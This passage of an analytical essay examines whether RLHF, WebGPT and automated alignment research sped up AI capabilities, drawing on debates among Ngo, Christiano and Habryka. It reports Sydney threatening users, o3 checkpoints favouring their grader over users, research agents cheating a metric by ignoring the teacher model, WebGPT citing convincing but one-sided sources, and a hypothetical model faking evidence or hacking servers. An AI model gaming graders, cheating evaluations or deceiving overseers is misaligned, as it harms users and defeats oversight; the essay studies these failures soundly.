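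OpenAI said in a footnote to its announcement that the deployed models were trained on the same human data as those in the paper, but with a "slightly different training method". In a later index of its models, it described text-davinci-002, a 2022 model, as the product of supervised training on answers that reviewers had rated highest. Only text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, used a reward model and PPO. For much of 2022, then, OpenAI was selling a model trained on human judgements without the reinforcement learning step of RLHF.

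### DeepMind gets there too

DeepMind was less interested in language. Its leaders, especially Demis Hassabis, thought an AI system needed a body, or at least a simulated world to act in, before its words could mean much. Ngo, who worked there at the time, recalls that the few people training models on language around 2018 and 2019 did so inside game-like environments.

Irving's arrival from OpenAI changed this, according to Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes at length. Irving argued that text contains the knowledge of people who live in the physical world, so a model could learn a great deal from text alone. He couldn't reveal what OpenAI was building, but he knew it had models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, and he told his new colleagues they needed to do better. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Others took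 over the scaling, and Irving led work on Sparrow, which added RLHF.

Sparrow's training was more explicitly about safety than InstructGPT's. DeepMind divided good conversation into separate rules, such as not making threats and not pretending to be human, and asked raters whether particular answers broke them. But the training was also a step towards a chatbot. Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, and later said of the work, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

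Ngo finds the safety case for this work suspicious. Some researchers at DeepMind, which specialised in reinforcement learning, had argued that language models were a safer route to advanced AI than reinforcement learning. Ngo replies that anyone who feared reinforcement learning should have been reluctant to pioneer RLHF. Alignment researchers at all three companies first enlarged language models and then added RLHF, which Ngo takes as evidence that the argument was insincere. This inference seems too strong. RLHF with a drift penalty keeps a model fairly close to one that imitates people, so someone could sensibly accept it while fearing systems that learn everything by trial and error.

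DeepMind's case weakens the idea that OpenAI's need for revenue produced the method. DeepMind had a rich parent company and no chatbot to sell, but it still built the same kind of system, Sparrow, under Irving, who had wanted to build one at OpenAI. Irving's convictions, or the method's own appeal, therefore explain Sparrow better than sales do.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022. It combined InstructGPT's methods with code from WebGPT, the company's web-browsing model. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and could not recall a consumer internet app growing faster. Microsoft and Google were soon competing openly to put chat assistants into their search engines.

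The alignment case for each earlier step is on record, but there is little record of one for the launch. Ngo, who was at OpenAI by then, doesn't clearly remember whether the team justified it in safety terms, and guesses that they thought someone else would release a chatbot if they didn't. Ngo points out that the most likely rivals were other groups led by people worried about alignment, who could have been reasoning the same way.

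### Did RLHF make the difference?

A few weeks later, Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. He still thought it was right to implement the basic method before trying harder ones, partly because researchers learn more from watching a system fail than from arguments about how it might fail. He also thought that RLHF had so far added little to anyone's revenue. Habryka disputed this in the comments. Their exchange is the most detailed attempt so far to estimate how much RLHF advanced capabilities as a side effect.

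Christiano's main premise was that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. In his view, it succeeded because it talked directly to the public instead of to developers, because anyone could easily try it, and because most people had not noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3. Habryka replied that RLHF was approximately the only thing that separated ChatGPT from GPT-3, which had been available for well over a year without causing nearly as much excitement. Christiano noted that this overstated the case, because the underlying model had also improved a lot.

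Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 offered a more direct comparison. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests that suggested a real but modest improvement. Another commenter had tried to hold conversations with 002, found them unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was obviously better the day it came out. Neither observation settles much, because OpenAI may have changed the training data between the two models as well as the method. 002 had also learned from human ratings, so the comparison can't show what a model trained without human feedback would have been like.

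In February 2023, Microsoft released a chat version of its Bing search engine, which called itself Sydney and sometimes insulted or threatened its users. Habryka, relying on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, took it to show what the next best method produced, and judged the result commercially unviable. Others answered that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had used RLHF. Habryka thought this plausible but was sceptical, and offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave Sydney with much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

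Sydney is weak evidence, since it rests on a guess about one product that also had a search engine attached. But the argument helped to separate typical quality from the risk of very bad answers, which Christiano and Habryka had been discussing as one thing. Side-by-side tests measure typical quality, but a large company deciding whether to launch a chatbot may care more about the rare terrible answer, because that is what reaches the newspapers. RLHF is plausibly better at preventing such answers, because demonstrations show a model only good answers, while comparisons also mark down bad answers that the model itself has produced. Christiano could therefore be right about typical quality while Habryka was right about what had been holding chatbots back. Hassabis's remark also supports Habryka's view, as does the 73% preference for InstructGPT over its supervised version, though most of those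 prompts were not conversations.

Ngo also objects that the original version of Christiano's defence left out both ChatGPT and the InstructGPT results, which Christiano had helped to produce. The hundredfold result matters less here than Ngo supposes, because it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. But Christiano should have addressed the comparison with the supervised model, which does isolate that effect.

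### Would others have built it anyway?

Christiano's next premise was that John Schulman's team would have developed RLHF if Christiano's own team had not. Habryka replied that a safety argument might have put Schulman off. Christiano was not persuaded, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

He also argued that if people had never adopted RLHF, it would most likely be because some cruder method worked just as well, so in either case his own work would have added little to capability. Habryka answered that people who worked on RLHF had argued differently before ChatGPT. They had said that the work was worth doing because it might well not happen without them, and that it could not be removing an important commercial obstacle because companies would then already have been working on it.

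Christiano replied that he had never thought RLHF would go undeveloped without his work. He saw value in doing it early, before it mattered commercially, so that alignment researchers could move on to the next problem. This position is consistent, but if having RLHF two years early helped safety research, companies also had it two years early. The defence therefore depends on how much safety researchers did with the extra time, and it is weakened because Christiano misjudged how large a model the follow-up methods needed. He thought this misjudgement was a stronger objection to his work than anything about ChatGPT.

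### From ten billion dollars to weeks

Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capability as an extra $10 billion of investment, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano called this totally unreasonable. He argued that OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, the invention of the transformer (the network design behind all these models) and the release of GPT-3 each needed a share of the credit too. In his view, if every important event got credit on that scale, the effects would add up to far more than all the variation in AI investment there was to explain.

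Habryka and Christiano had different totals in mind. Habryka put all AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including internal spending by large technology companies. Habryka guessed that investment might vary by about 50% from year to year, with half of that variation depending on which products took off. By that estimate, $50–125 billion depended on products, and $10 billion is 8–20% of that amount. It is only 2–5% of total investment, and Christiano said he could probably agree to that figure.

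Another commenter thought the total was far too high. If four companies each spent $50 billion, with two dollars spent on equipment for every dollar of salary, each would have to hire about 55,000 people, when their entire workforces were roughly 100,000 to 200,000. This commenter guessed a total of about $50 billion for the major companies, and $10 billion would be a very large effect relative to that.

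Christiano then guessed that a lasting 2–5% rise in investment would bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks, and that a one-year rise would do so by less than a week. This fits his overall estimate that the ChatGPT release brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka thought that investment inspired by ChatGPT would go more directly towards general AI than most investment does, and so would speed up its arrival three to five times as much per dollar. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks. Habryka then raised his estimate to eight to sixteen weeks to account for the chance that a race between Microsoft and Google would change the whole field.

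Much of the remaining gap therefore comes from one multiplier, and Habryka admitted to being very unsure of it. No one has measured any of these quantities. The later growth of AI investment doesn't by itself support the larger estimate, because the two were arguing about how much of that growth was due to ChatGPT. Weeks of delay may also be the wrong unit, because Habryka's greatest worry was that ChatGPT had brought in more competitors, which would make AI harder to regulate whenever it arrived.

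Christiano later guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had made him one of the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not one of the top ten, and had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they had helped train large language models at all, and he considered RLHF a side issue.

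### What the company added to the technique

The claim that a company's needs turn safety research into capability research fits the origins of RLHF poorly. Christiano had the idea before he joined OpenAI, chose it for reasons he had published, and demonstrated it on robots and video games when there was no product to improve. The overlap between RLHF and capability research explains much of what followed.

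OpenAI mattered more once it had customers, because they supplied prompts that seem to have been very valuable. Ouyang and colleagues thought that models trained on academic collections were rated below InstructGPT partly because those collections favour tasks that a computer can mark easily, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. A university group could have copied the algorithm from the 2017 paper, but it had no customers to collect requests from. The comparison between the models is not entirely fair, because OpenAI's contractors judged them on the kinds of prompt that InstructGPT had trained on. Even so, it suggests that an academic version of RLHF would have been a less useful product and attracted less investment.

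It is harder to tell whether commercial demand also drew people away from the next steps in alignment. The production work grew into its own team and then into ChatGPT. Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on scalable oversight, and neither went very far. Commercial demand would explain this, but so would Christiano's view that the models of the time were too weak for such methods. OpenAI has not published a record of how many people it assigned to each kind of work, and when, which would help to decide between the two explanations.

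The launch of ChatGPT is the clearest case of an organisational choice, because OpenAI decided to put a chatbot on a free public website while DeepMind was keeping a similar one in the laboratory. Christiano's defence of RLHF strengthens this part of the case. If the interface mattered much more than the method, responsibility for the investment boom shifts from alignment researchers towards the people who chose to release ChatGPT. Christiano allowed that one could reasonably call the release a very destructive decision by OpenAI. If Habryka was right, however, the alignment team had already removed the main obstacle to selling chatbots, and OpenAI only had to recognise the opportunity.

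### Learning to please the grader

Human feedback is now one part of a larger training process. Anthropic began replacing some human comparisons with judgements by AI models in 2022, and academics at Stanford found a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Laboratories also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Work that no program can check still needs a judge, and Ngo expects that the lack of better ways to grade it could be the next big bottleneck for capability. Research on overseeing AI systems would then serve both safety and capability, as RLHF did. Ngo fears that the methods will be good enough to train the next model but not to supervise a much more capable one.

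The weakness that the drift penalty was meant to contain has also become easier to study. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it followed. The later versions followed the grader more often. InstructGPT's hedging about the pumpkin might have been a harmless fault in what its graders rewarded, but a model that works out what its grader wants and prefers that to what its users want could look well aligned whenever it expected to be graded.

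Christiano argued in 2023 that RLHF would make realistic failures of this kind easier to produce and examine. The o3 experiment gives his argument some support, although it concerned reinforcement learning in general and came nine years after the first RLHF paper. Only OpenAI, a frontier laboratory, had the successive versions of o3, so Apollo could not have run the experiment without its cooperation.

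## Web browsing and tool use: the WebGPT project

ChatGPT took much of its code from WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web and support its answers with quotations. Unlike early RLHF, WebGPT was developed at a company that already had customers, so commercial pressure could have shaped the project from early on. But the idea came from people who worked on safety. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues thank Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project, and Dario Amodei for suggesting work on factual errors in language models.

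### A browser made of text

At each step, the model received a written summary of its situation, including the question and the text of the page it was on. It had to reply with one command from a fixed list, which let it search Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. The program ignored any other reply but counted it as a move. The model then received a new summary, which was its only memory of what it had done.

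Suppose someone asks why ice floats. The model might search for the question, open a physics page, scroll down and quote two sentences about density. The program saves the quotation with the page's title and domain name. When the model ends its browsing or reaches its limit on actions or quoted text, the program gives it the question again with the saved quotations, and the model writes its answer from them.

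GPT-3 couldn't use these commands without further training, so contractors answered about 6,000 questions using a graphical version of the browser, and the team trained the model to imitate what they did. Most questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors also made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of the model's answers, and the team used most of these to train a reward model, much as it did for InstructGPT.

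Nakano and colleagues tried reinforcement learning against this reward model, but a simpler method worked better. They had the imitation-trained model attempt each question 64 times, with no further training, and kept the answer the reward model scored highest. This uses far more computing power per question, but the model can visit many more websites, and the reward model can score the answers after the browsing is done.

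Repeated attempts make rare answers likely to turn up. If one attempt in 20 produces an excellent answer, the chance of getting at least one in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. If false answers with impressive quotations are equally common, the 64 answers will probably include both kinds, and the quality of the one selected will depend on whether the reward model scores the excellent ones higher.

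### How good the answers were

The table shows how often people preferred the answers of the largest models, which had 175 billion parameters. Ties count as half.

| Comparison | Preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Best of 64 attempts, against answers the contractors wrote using the same browser | 56% |
| Best of 64 attempts, against the highest-voted Reddit answer | 69% |
| Best of 64 attempts, against one attempt by the same model | 68% |
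| Model with reinforcement learning, against the model trained only by imitation | 58% |

A model that only imitates people would not normally beat them, so the 56% win rate suggests that the system learned something from the comparisons that it had not learned from the demonstrations. But it could also have won by making fewer careless mistakes than the people it copied.

The 69% preference over the Reddit answers is more striking but harder to interpret. The team removed the quotations and citations from WebGPT's answers and hired new contractors to compare them, giving only brief instructions. The two kinds of answer still differed in style, and many questions on the forum attract only a few low-effort replies. Nakano and colleagues considered the comparison with their own contractors' answers more meaningful. Still, an earlier system, which used much less computing power, had beaten the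 Reddit answers only 23% of the time.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the best WebGPT model gave true answers 75% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time. It did better than GPT-3 on both measures but worse than humans. With one prompt, GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, which counts as true but not informative. WebGPT nearly always tried to answer, and sometimes relied on a very unreliable source. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

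The team believed that WebGPT also invented fewer facts than GPT-3, but did not test this directly because contractors found subtle inventions hard to spot. They warned that citations made the answers look more authoritative, so people might trust them too much. WebGPT could therefore make fewer false statements than GPT-3 and still mislead people more often.

### The alignment case

Hilton explained the safety argument to Chris Patrick, a science writer, in *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*. People train a model by rewarding good answers, but they often can't tell whether an answer is true. If they reward falsehoods that sound right, they teach the model to deceive them. Quotations make answers easier to check, because checking whether a passage supports a claim takes less expertise than checking the claim itself.

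Hilton's greater worry was a much more capable model, which he called GPT-10. If its training had rewarded it for fooling people, it might edit a Wikipedia page and then cite the page as evidence. If its developers blocked that, it might break into Wikipedia's servers. Hilton did not think WebGPT was anywhere near capable of this. He classed the project as scalable oversight, but thought that "most of the benefit of WebGPT is practice", because researchers would learn how to align each model by aligning the one before it.

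Nakano and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in the argument. Their training rewarded WebGPT for finding quotations that contractors would find convincing, even if other sources contradicted them. WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question, which they saw as an early sign of this problem. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and harder questions, and suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim, as in debate.

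WebGPT's value for oversight depended heavily on what came next, and its contributors moved on to different work. William Saunders and Jeff Wu helped write OpenAI's 2022 paper on self-critiquing models, which point out flaws in answers to help people judge them. This was close to the next step that the alignment argument required. Hilton spent the first half of 2022 making a version of WebGPT that people could chat with. Chat might help users question an answer, but it is also an obvious way to make a product more appealing.

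### What the staff remember

Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, recalls in *What just happened?* that John Schulman argued for treating WebGPT as an alignment project, roughly because models would be more honest if they could look things up. This argument was enough to attract several researchers who cared about alignment, including Hilton, Wu and Saunders. Ngo now counts WebGPT among the bad work that this style of reasoning produced.

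Another researcher, apparently Leo Gao, was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team but did not work on WebGPT. In a comment on the essay, this researcher remembers telling everyone involved that the argument was "obviously not a good theory of impact". If the memory is accurate, the researcher objected without knowing that ChatGPT would follow, and the team continued after hearing the objection.

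This is a good objection to the argument as Ngo remembers it. A model that looks things up has better information, but it is honest only if it faithfully reports the information it has. A dishonest model could use a search engine to find better support for its lies. Hilton's version is stronger because it relies on people checking the model's sources and doesn't assume that access to sources makes a model honest. Schulman and Hilton may have had different reasons for working on the same project, or Ngo may have remembered a simplified version five years later.

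In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), Hilton listed WebGPT as part of the company's recent alignment research, replying to people who thought OpenAI was not working on alignment methods for systems that humans cannot supervise. In the discussion, Oliver Habryka said WebGPT had no obvious relevance to safety and guessed that people were working on it mainly to advance capability. Hilton answered that he had led the project and wanted to explore scalable oversight and truthfulness.

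Habryka was surprised to learn how much of the project came from people who seemed to care mainly about safety, and expected to change his view of OpenAI somewhat as a result. He still thought the case for WebGPT was weak. Since he was a critic with no reason to flatter the team, his surprise makes it unlikely that the researchers, at least those he knew, were deliberately presenting capability research as safety research. Working at OpenAI may still have made a weak argument seem stronger to them.

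### “Reinforcement learning on the internet”

Habryka objected to the direction of the research, which he described as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet". He did not think connecting GPT-3 to the web was dangerous in itself. This kind of training rewards a model for pursuing goals over many steps, in a place where its actions can have permanent effects and people can't easily supervise it. He expected WebGPT mainly to draw more people into such work, and pointed to Adept, a start-up already trying something similar.

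The description fits only part of the project. The team trained some versions with reinforcement learning while they had live access to the web, but the best results came from choosing the best of 64 answers from a version that was not trained this way. Choosing among answers does not change the model, so it can't teach the model new habits. Nakano and colleagues thought the risk was very low because the browser could not fill in forms and the model was far too weak to get around that restriction. They wrote that developers should have to meet a higher standard of proof before giving more capable models access to the web, even during training.

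Hilton had already replied to a similar concern in an essay on truthful language models. He argued that more capable models need less access to the outside world to cause harm. Restrictions on that access would therefore have to be severe to make much difference, and would then greatly hinder research. He preferred to find problems early, while mistakes did little damage, and to develop good habits of checking for risk. He thought researchers should consider carefully before training models on tasks that require real effects on the world, which he saw as a clear line.

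Habryka could not follow the first part of this argument. He thought that if a capable model can do harm with very little access, that is a reason to restrict access more. He agreed that finding problems early was worthwhile, but wanted strong safeguards and a clear statement that this kind of research should soon stop. He thought WebGPT had provided neither.

Christiano defended the project at greater length, arguing that most of the danger came from making models smarter, so a less intelligent model with web access was better than a more intelligent one without it. He thought a model clever enough to do serious damage through a browser would probably find another way, and developers who relied on keeping it offline would be in a very fragile position. He would have judged the project quite differently if it had carried even 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's work. In his view, what researchers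 could learn from examples of a WebGPT successor cheating to earn rewards would outweigh the direct danger.

Christiano also said that the team had wondered early on whether the risks were significant, and that he had told them the case for worrying was very weak. He thought they probably would not have gone ahead if the case had been strong, partly because Hilton was involved. This supports the idea that researchers at OpenAI had real control over the project. But Christiano had helped to suggest the project, so he was not a neutral adviser. He also feared that OpenAI would take risks elsewhere despite good arguments against them.

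The two men were partly arguing about different harms. Christiano's case is strong on the danger from WebGPT itself, which is not reported to have hurt anyone, but weaker on how the project might speed up the field. He thought nearly all acceleration came from training larger models and from products that bring in money and excitement. He allowed that WebGPT might attract interest because it was a cool thing to do with AI, and could imagine this making its publication harmful on balance, though he did not think so. ChatGPT, which came out after this exchange, inherited WebGPT's code, so by Christiano's own standard WebGPT's largest side effect on capability came through that product.

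### Would others have given models the web?

Several groups with no connection to OpenAI's alignment researchers were giving language models access to tools. In September 2022, Adept demonstrated ACT-1, a model that clicked and typed in a web browser to carry out written requests. A month later, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct. They showed a large language model a few worked examples that alternated written reasoning with actions, such as searching Wikipedia, and the model followed the same pattern on new questions.

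Meta followed with Toolformer in February 2023. Toolformer had a model insert requests to tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, into ordinary text, kept the requests whose results made the next words easier to predict, and then trained the model on the text with those requests included. Neither ReAct nor Toolformer needed contractors to compare answers, and none of the three was an alignment project.

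These systems show that companies and academics wanted tool use for its own sake, but all three came after WebGPT, so we can't infer from them what would have happened without it. ReAct and Toolformer both cite WebGPT, and Adept's chief executive had previously run engineering at OpenAI. Habryka correctly predicted that others would go in this direction, but they may have been heading there anyway.

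Earlier work is better evidence for that. Nakano and colleagues mention researchers who used imitation and reinforcement learning to train systems to operate web browsers in 2017 and 2018. In 2019, another team trained a system to search and scroll through a document to answer questions, and proposed extending this to the whole web. A commenter in the 2022 discussion pointed out that Facebook's AI researchers had connected a language model to a search engine about six months before WebGPT came out. Habryka replied that Facebook's system only wrote a query and received some documents, whereas WebGPT chose its own links and could start new searches. WebGPT did act more independently, but this was not a large technical advance.

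Google's LaMDA, a chat model described in January 2022, could also consult a search system and a calculator. Google wanted it to make fewer unsupported claims, which is close to the reason Hilton gave for WebGPT. Any company that wants people to trust what its chatbot says has a motive to solve this problem. Without WebGPT, language models would very likely have started using search engines no more than a year or so later, and perhaps with little delay. The argument that the work would have happened anyway is stronger here than for RLHF, where the early teams had many people in common.

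Even if others were going to build searching models anyway, WebGPT may not have been a good use of alignment researchers' time. The project would have done less to speed up capability, but alignment researchers would also have had less reason to build such a model themselves. They would have needed to contribute something that product teams were likely to neglect, such as finding out whether quotations help people catch a model's mistakes. WebGPT made a start on this question but didn't measure whether quotations have that effect.

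### From WebGPT to Dots

The evidence linking WebGPT to ChatGPT comes from people who were there. According to *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, Hilton handed his chat version of WebGPT to Schulman when he left OpenAI, and it eventually became ChatGPT. A researcher who was on the team at about that time told Ngo that ChatGPT was "WebGPT minus the Web". Ngo explains in *What just happened?* that WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the training on human feedback, and that ChatGPT left out the browsing, which was unreliable.

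When OpenAI removed browsing, it also removed the quotations that let people check the answers. The product kept the parts of WebGPT that made it pleasant to use, but the alignment case had depended on the quotations. OpenAI may have removed browsing because of commercial pressure, since an unreliable feature can spoil a launch. But a careful research team might also have removed a browser that didn't work well, and OpenAI restored browsing within months.

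In March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins that connected ChatGPT to outside services and named WebGPT as one of the inspirations for ChatGPT's new browsing feature. The feature used Bing, as WebGPT had, and could read pages but not fill in forms. By then the company was presenting web access mainly as a way to give users current information.

Later agents resemble WebGPT, but that alone does not show that they descend directly from it. In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, which searches the web for several minutes and writes a report with citations. The company said it had trained the system with reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, so Habryka's description fits it better than it fitted the best version of WebGPT. WebGPT could only search, read and quote, whereas Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, can browse without being asked, send email and buy things through accounts that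 the user connects, as *Fortune* reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Dots therefore carry out tasks with real effects on the world, which is where Hilton had drawn his line in 2022.

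## Building AI systems to do alignment research

Frontier laboratories are now building AI systems to do alignment research. This decision resembles the disputed ones over RLHF and WebGPT, except that its results are not yet known. A system that does alignment research well can probably do capability research too, so the plan could, as a side effect, advance capabilities much more than RLHF did.

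### The plan of 2022 and 2023

In August 2022, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeff Wu described the plan in *Our approach to alignment research*, on OpenAI's website. OpenAI would train models on human feedback, then train models to help people evaluate work that people could not judge unaided, and finally train models to do alignment research. People would increasingly review the models' research instead of producing their own.

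They thought this could work because evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it, particularly with AI help. A system would need human-level ability only in the relevant subjects, and they expected such a system to be easier to align than one much smarter than people. They also saw language models as a convenient starting point, since the models had already absorbed a lot about human values from their training text and did not pursue goals of their own by default. But they admitted that the least capable model able to help might already be dangerous if misaligned.

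In July 2023, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, launched the Superalignment team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. They planned to then run it with large amounts of computing power to align superintelligent systems step by step. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, less than a year after promising it a share of the company's computing power, and Leike moved to Anthropic. Ngo guesses in *What just happened?* that Leike played a significant part in Anthropic's recent push to automate alignment research.

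Much of the plan depends on research being easier to check than to produce. This is true of most mathematical proofs, but less obviously true of an argument that a training method will still work on a far more capable model, because nobody can run the test until that model exists.

### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model acts as the teacher of a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to train systems that know more than they do. The researchers measured how much of the performance gap the stronger model recovered:

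(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*),

where *w* is the weak teacher's score, *s* is the strong model's score after learning from that teacher, and *c* is the best score the strong model could reach, for which the researchers trained it on correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the strong model could get 80%. If the strong model reaches 64.6% after learning from the teacher, it has recovered 23% of the gap.

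Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem, sharing their findings on a forum. After five more days they recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

The best method also worked on mathematics (94%) and less well on coding (47%). When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, it made no statistically significant difference. Some of the agents cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. It had deliberately chosen a problem with a single objective score, so the 97% is good evidence that agents can search quickly when they can measure their progress, but much weaker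 evidence about the rest of alignment research.

A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten faults to fix in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier work, propose a training method, write the code and train the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result and posted it where all five agents could see it.

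The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their progress on three to five tests, which favoured methods that improved the model's score on every test over methods that did very well on one. A method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on one test and 10% on another would have a geometric mean of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. The best methods closed 82% of the gap for deception but only 26% for sycophancy. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents didn't know about.

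Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on every one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison favours the agents, because the agents' result for each fault was the best of roughly 150 methods, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents also did no better when they started from a human idea, which may be more telling. People's contribution was to choose the faults and build the tests.

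The last part of the study came closest to a commercial product. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. On an automated audit of the ten faults, the resulting model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received all of Anthropic's alignment training. The winning data set had only about 2,400 examples. The unfinished model had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only the faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. Even so, this is alignment work aimed at production models, and a company could use it to finish a model more cheaply.

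### Why the skill transfers

Suppose an AI agent is trying to make a model less sycophantic. It reads what others have tried, picks an approach, and writes examples in which a user insists on a wrong answer and the model politely sticks to the right one. It writes the training code, starts the run and fixes whatever breaks. Then it compares the new scores with the old ones, decides whether the difference is more than noise, and chooses what to try next.

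An agent trying to improve a model's mathematics would go through the same steps, with worked solutions in place of the stubborn users. Debugging code and telling a real improvement from a lucky run are useful for both jobs. In the August experiment, only the description of the fault, the survey of earlier work and the tests were specific to alignment. Replacing these with their mathematical equivalents would produce an automated capability researcher. The experiment's rules excluded methods that clearly lowered a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but not methods that raised them.

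Using existing agents for alignment research adds less to capability than training agents to be better at it. Both Anthropic experiments used models the company had already built, so they probably added little to capability directly. A company that trains a model to be a better alignment researcher can assign the improved model to any project.

Ngo objects mainly to training models to be better at alignment research, which Ngo considers extremely similar to making them better at capability research. In Ngo's view, people justify this training by pointing to possible futures in which the two skills differ. Ngo can easily imagine that if laboratories had tried to automate alignment research a few years earlier, they would have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This is speculative but plausible, because anyone who wanted a model to think about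 hard conceptual problems would have had good reason to let it think for longer.

The rival explanation, that others would have automated research anyway, is strong here because companies sell coding agents and want their own engineers to work faster. They would be doing this even if nobody had proposed using the results for alignment. In the case of RLHF, a product grew out of alignment research, but alignment researchers are now borrowing tools that companies also develop for sale. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its August study, saying that AI is beginning to build itself and that safety researchers therefore need automation to keep pace.

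### Judging work that no program can score

Anthropic says that alignment research, unlike capability research, often involves "fuzzier" problems, whose answers are hard to verify. A laboratory that wants to automate this work needs a way to judge it, and that method would also be valuable for products.

Suppose researchers find a way for people, with AI help, to tell reliably which of two research proposals is better. Their company can collect thousands of these judgements and use RLHF to train its main model to write better proposals. It can then do the same for business plans or legal advice, which customers will pay for and no program can check. Anthropic proposes something close to the first step, for research proposals. If its agents found much better methods of weak-to-strong supervision, it could use those methods to train agents to evaluate fuzzier tasks, such as scoping research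 projects. Any research team would want that ability, including one working on capability.

If alignment research depends more on fuzzy judgement than capability research does, better methods of judging should help alignment more. But products can benefit from these methods much sooner. A company can sell legal advice once its model is usually right and cheaper than a lawyer, whereas alignment needs methods that also work on much more capable models, and Ngo fears these will fail on such models.

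### How far research automation has come

In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team set out to build an automated alignment researcher, but the company now aims to build a general AI researcher, with alignment as one of several uses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and adds that it "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Commercial pressure could explain the broader aim, but OpenAI may also have found that the skills needed for alignment research are very hard to separate from those needed for other AI research.

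OpenAI acknowledges that the programme may not be safe. It wrote that it did not yet know how to get all the way to aligned AI that fully improves itself, and that it could not assume alignment would keep pace. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about the dangers at the same time and called for companies to slow down voluntarily.

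In November, OpenAI published a follow-up subtitled *The jagged frontier*. The table shows OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Work that would take a person two to four hours | 46% in October, 23% in March |
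| Work that would take a person four to eight hours | 35% in October, 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August to mid-October |
| Writing code to run models and serve them to users | 25%, August to mid-October |

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain all of the improvement. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In the September figures, high-level planning made up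 a minimal part of what the agents wrote.

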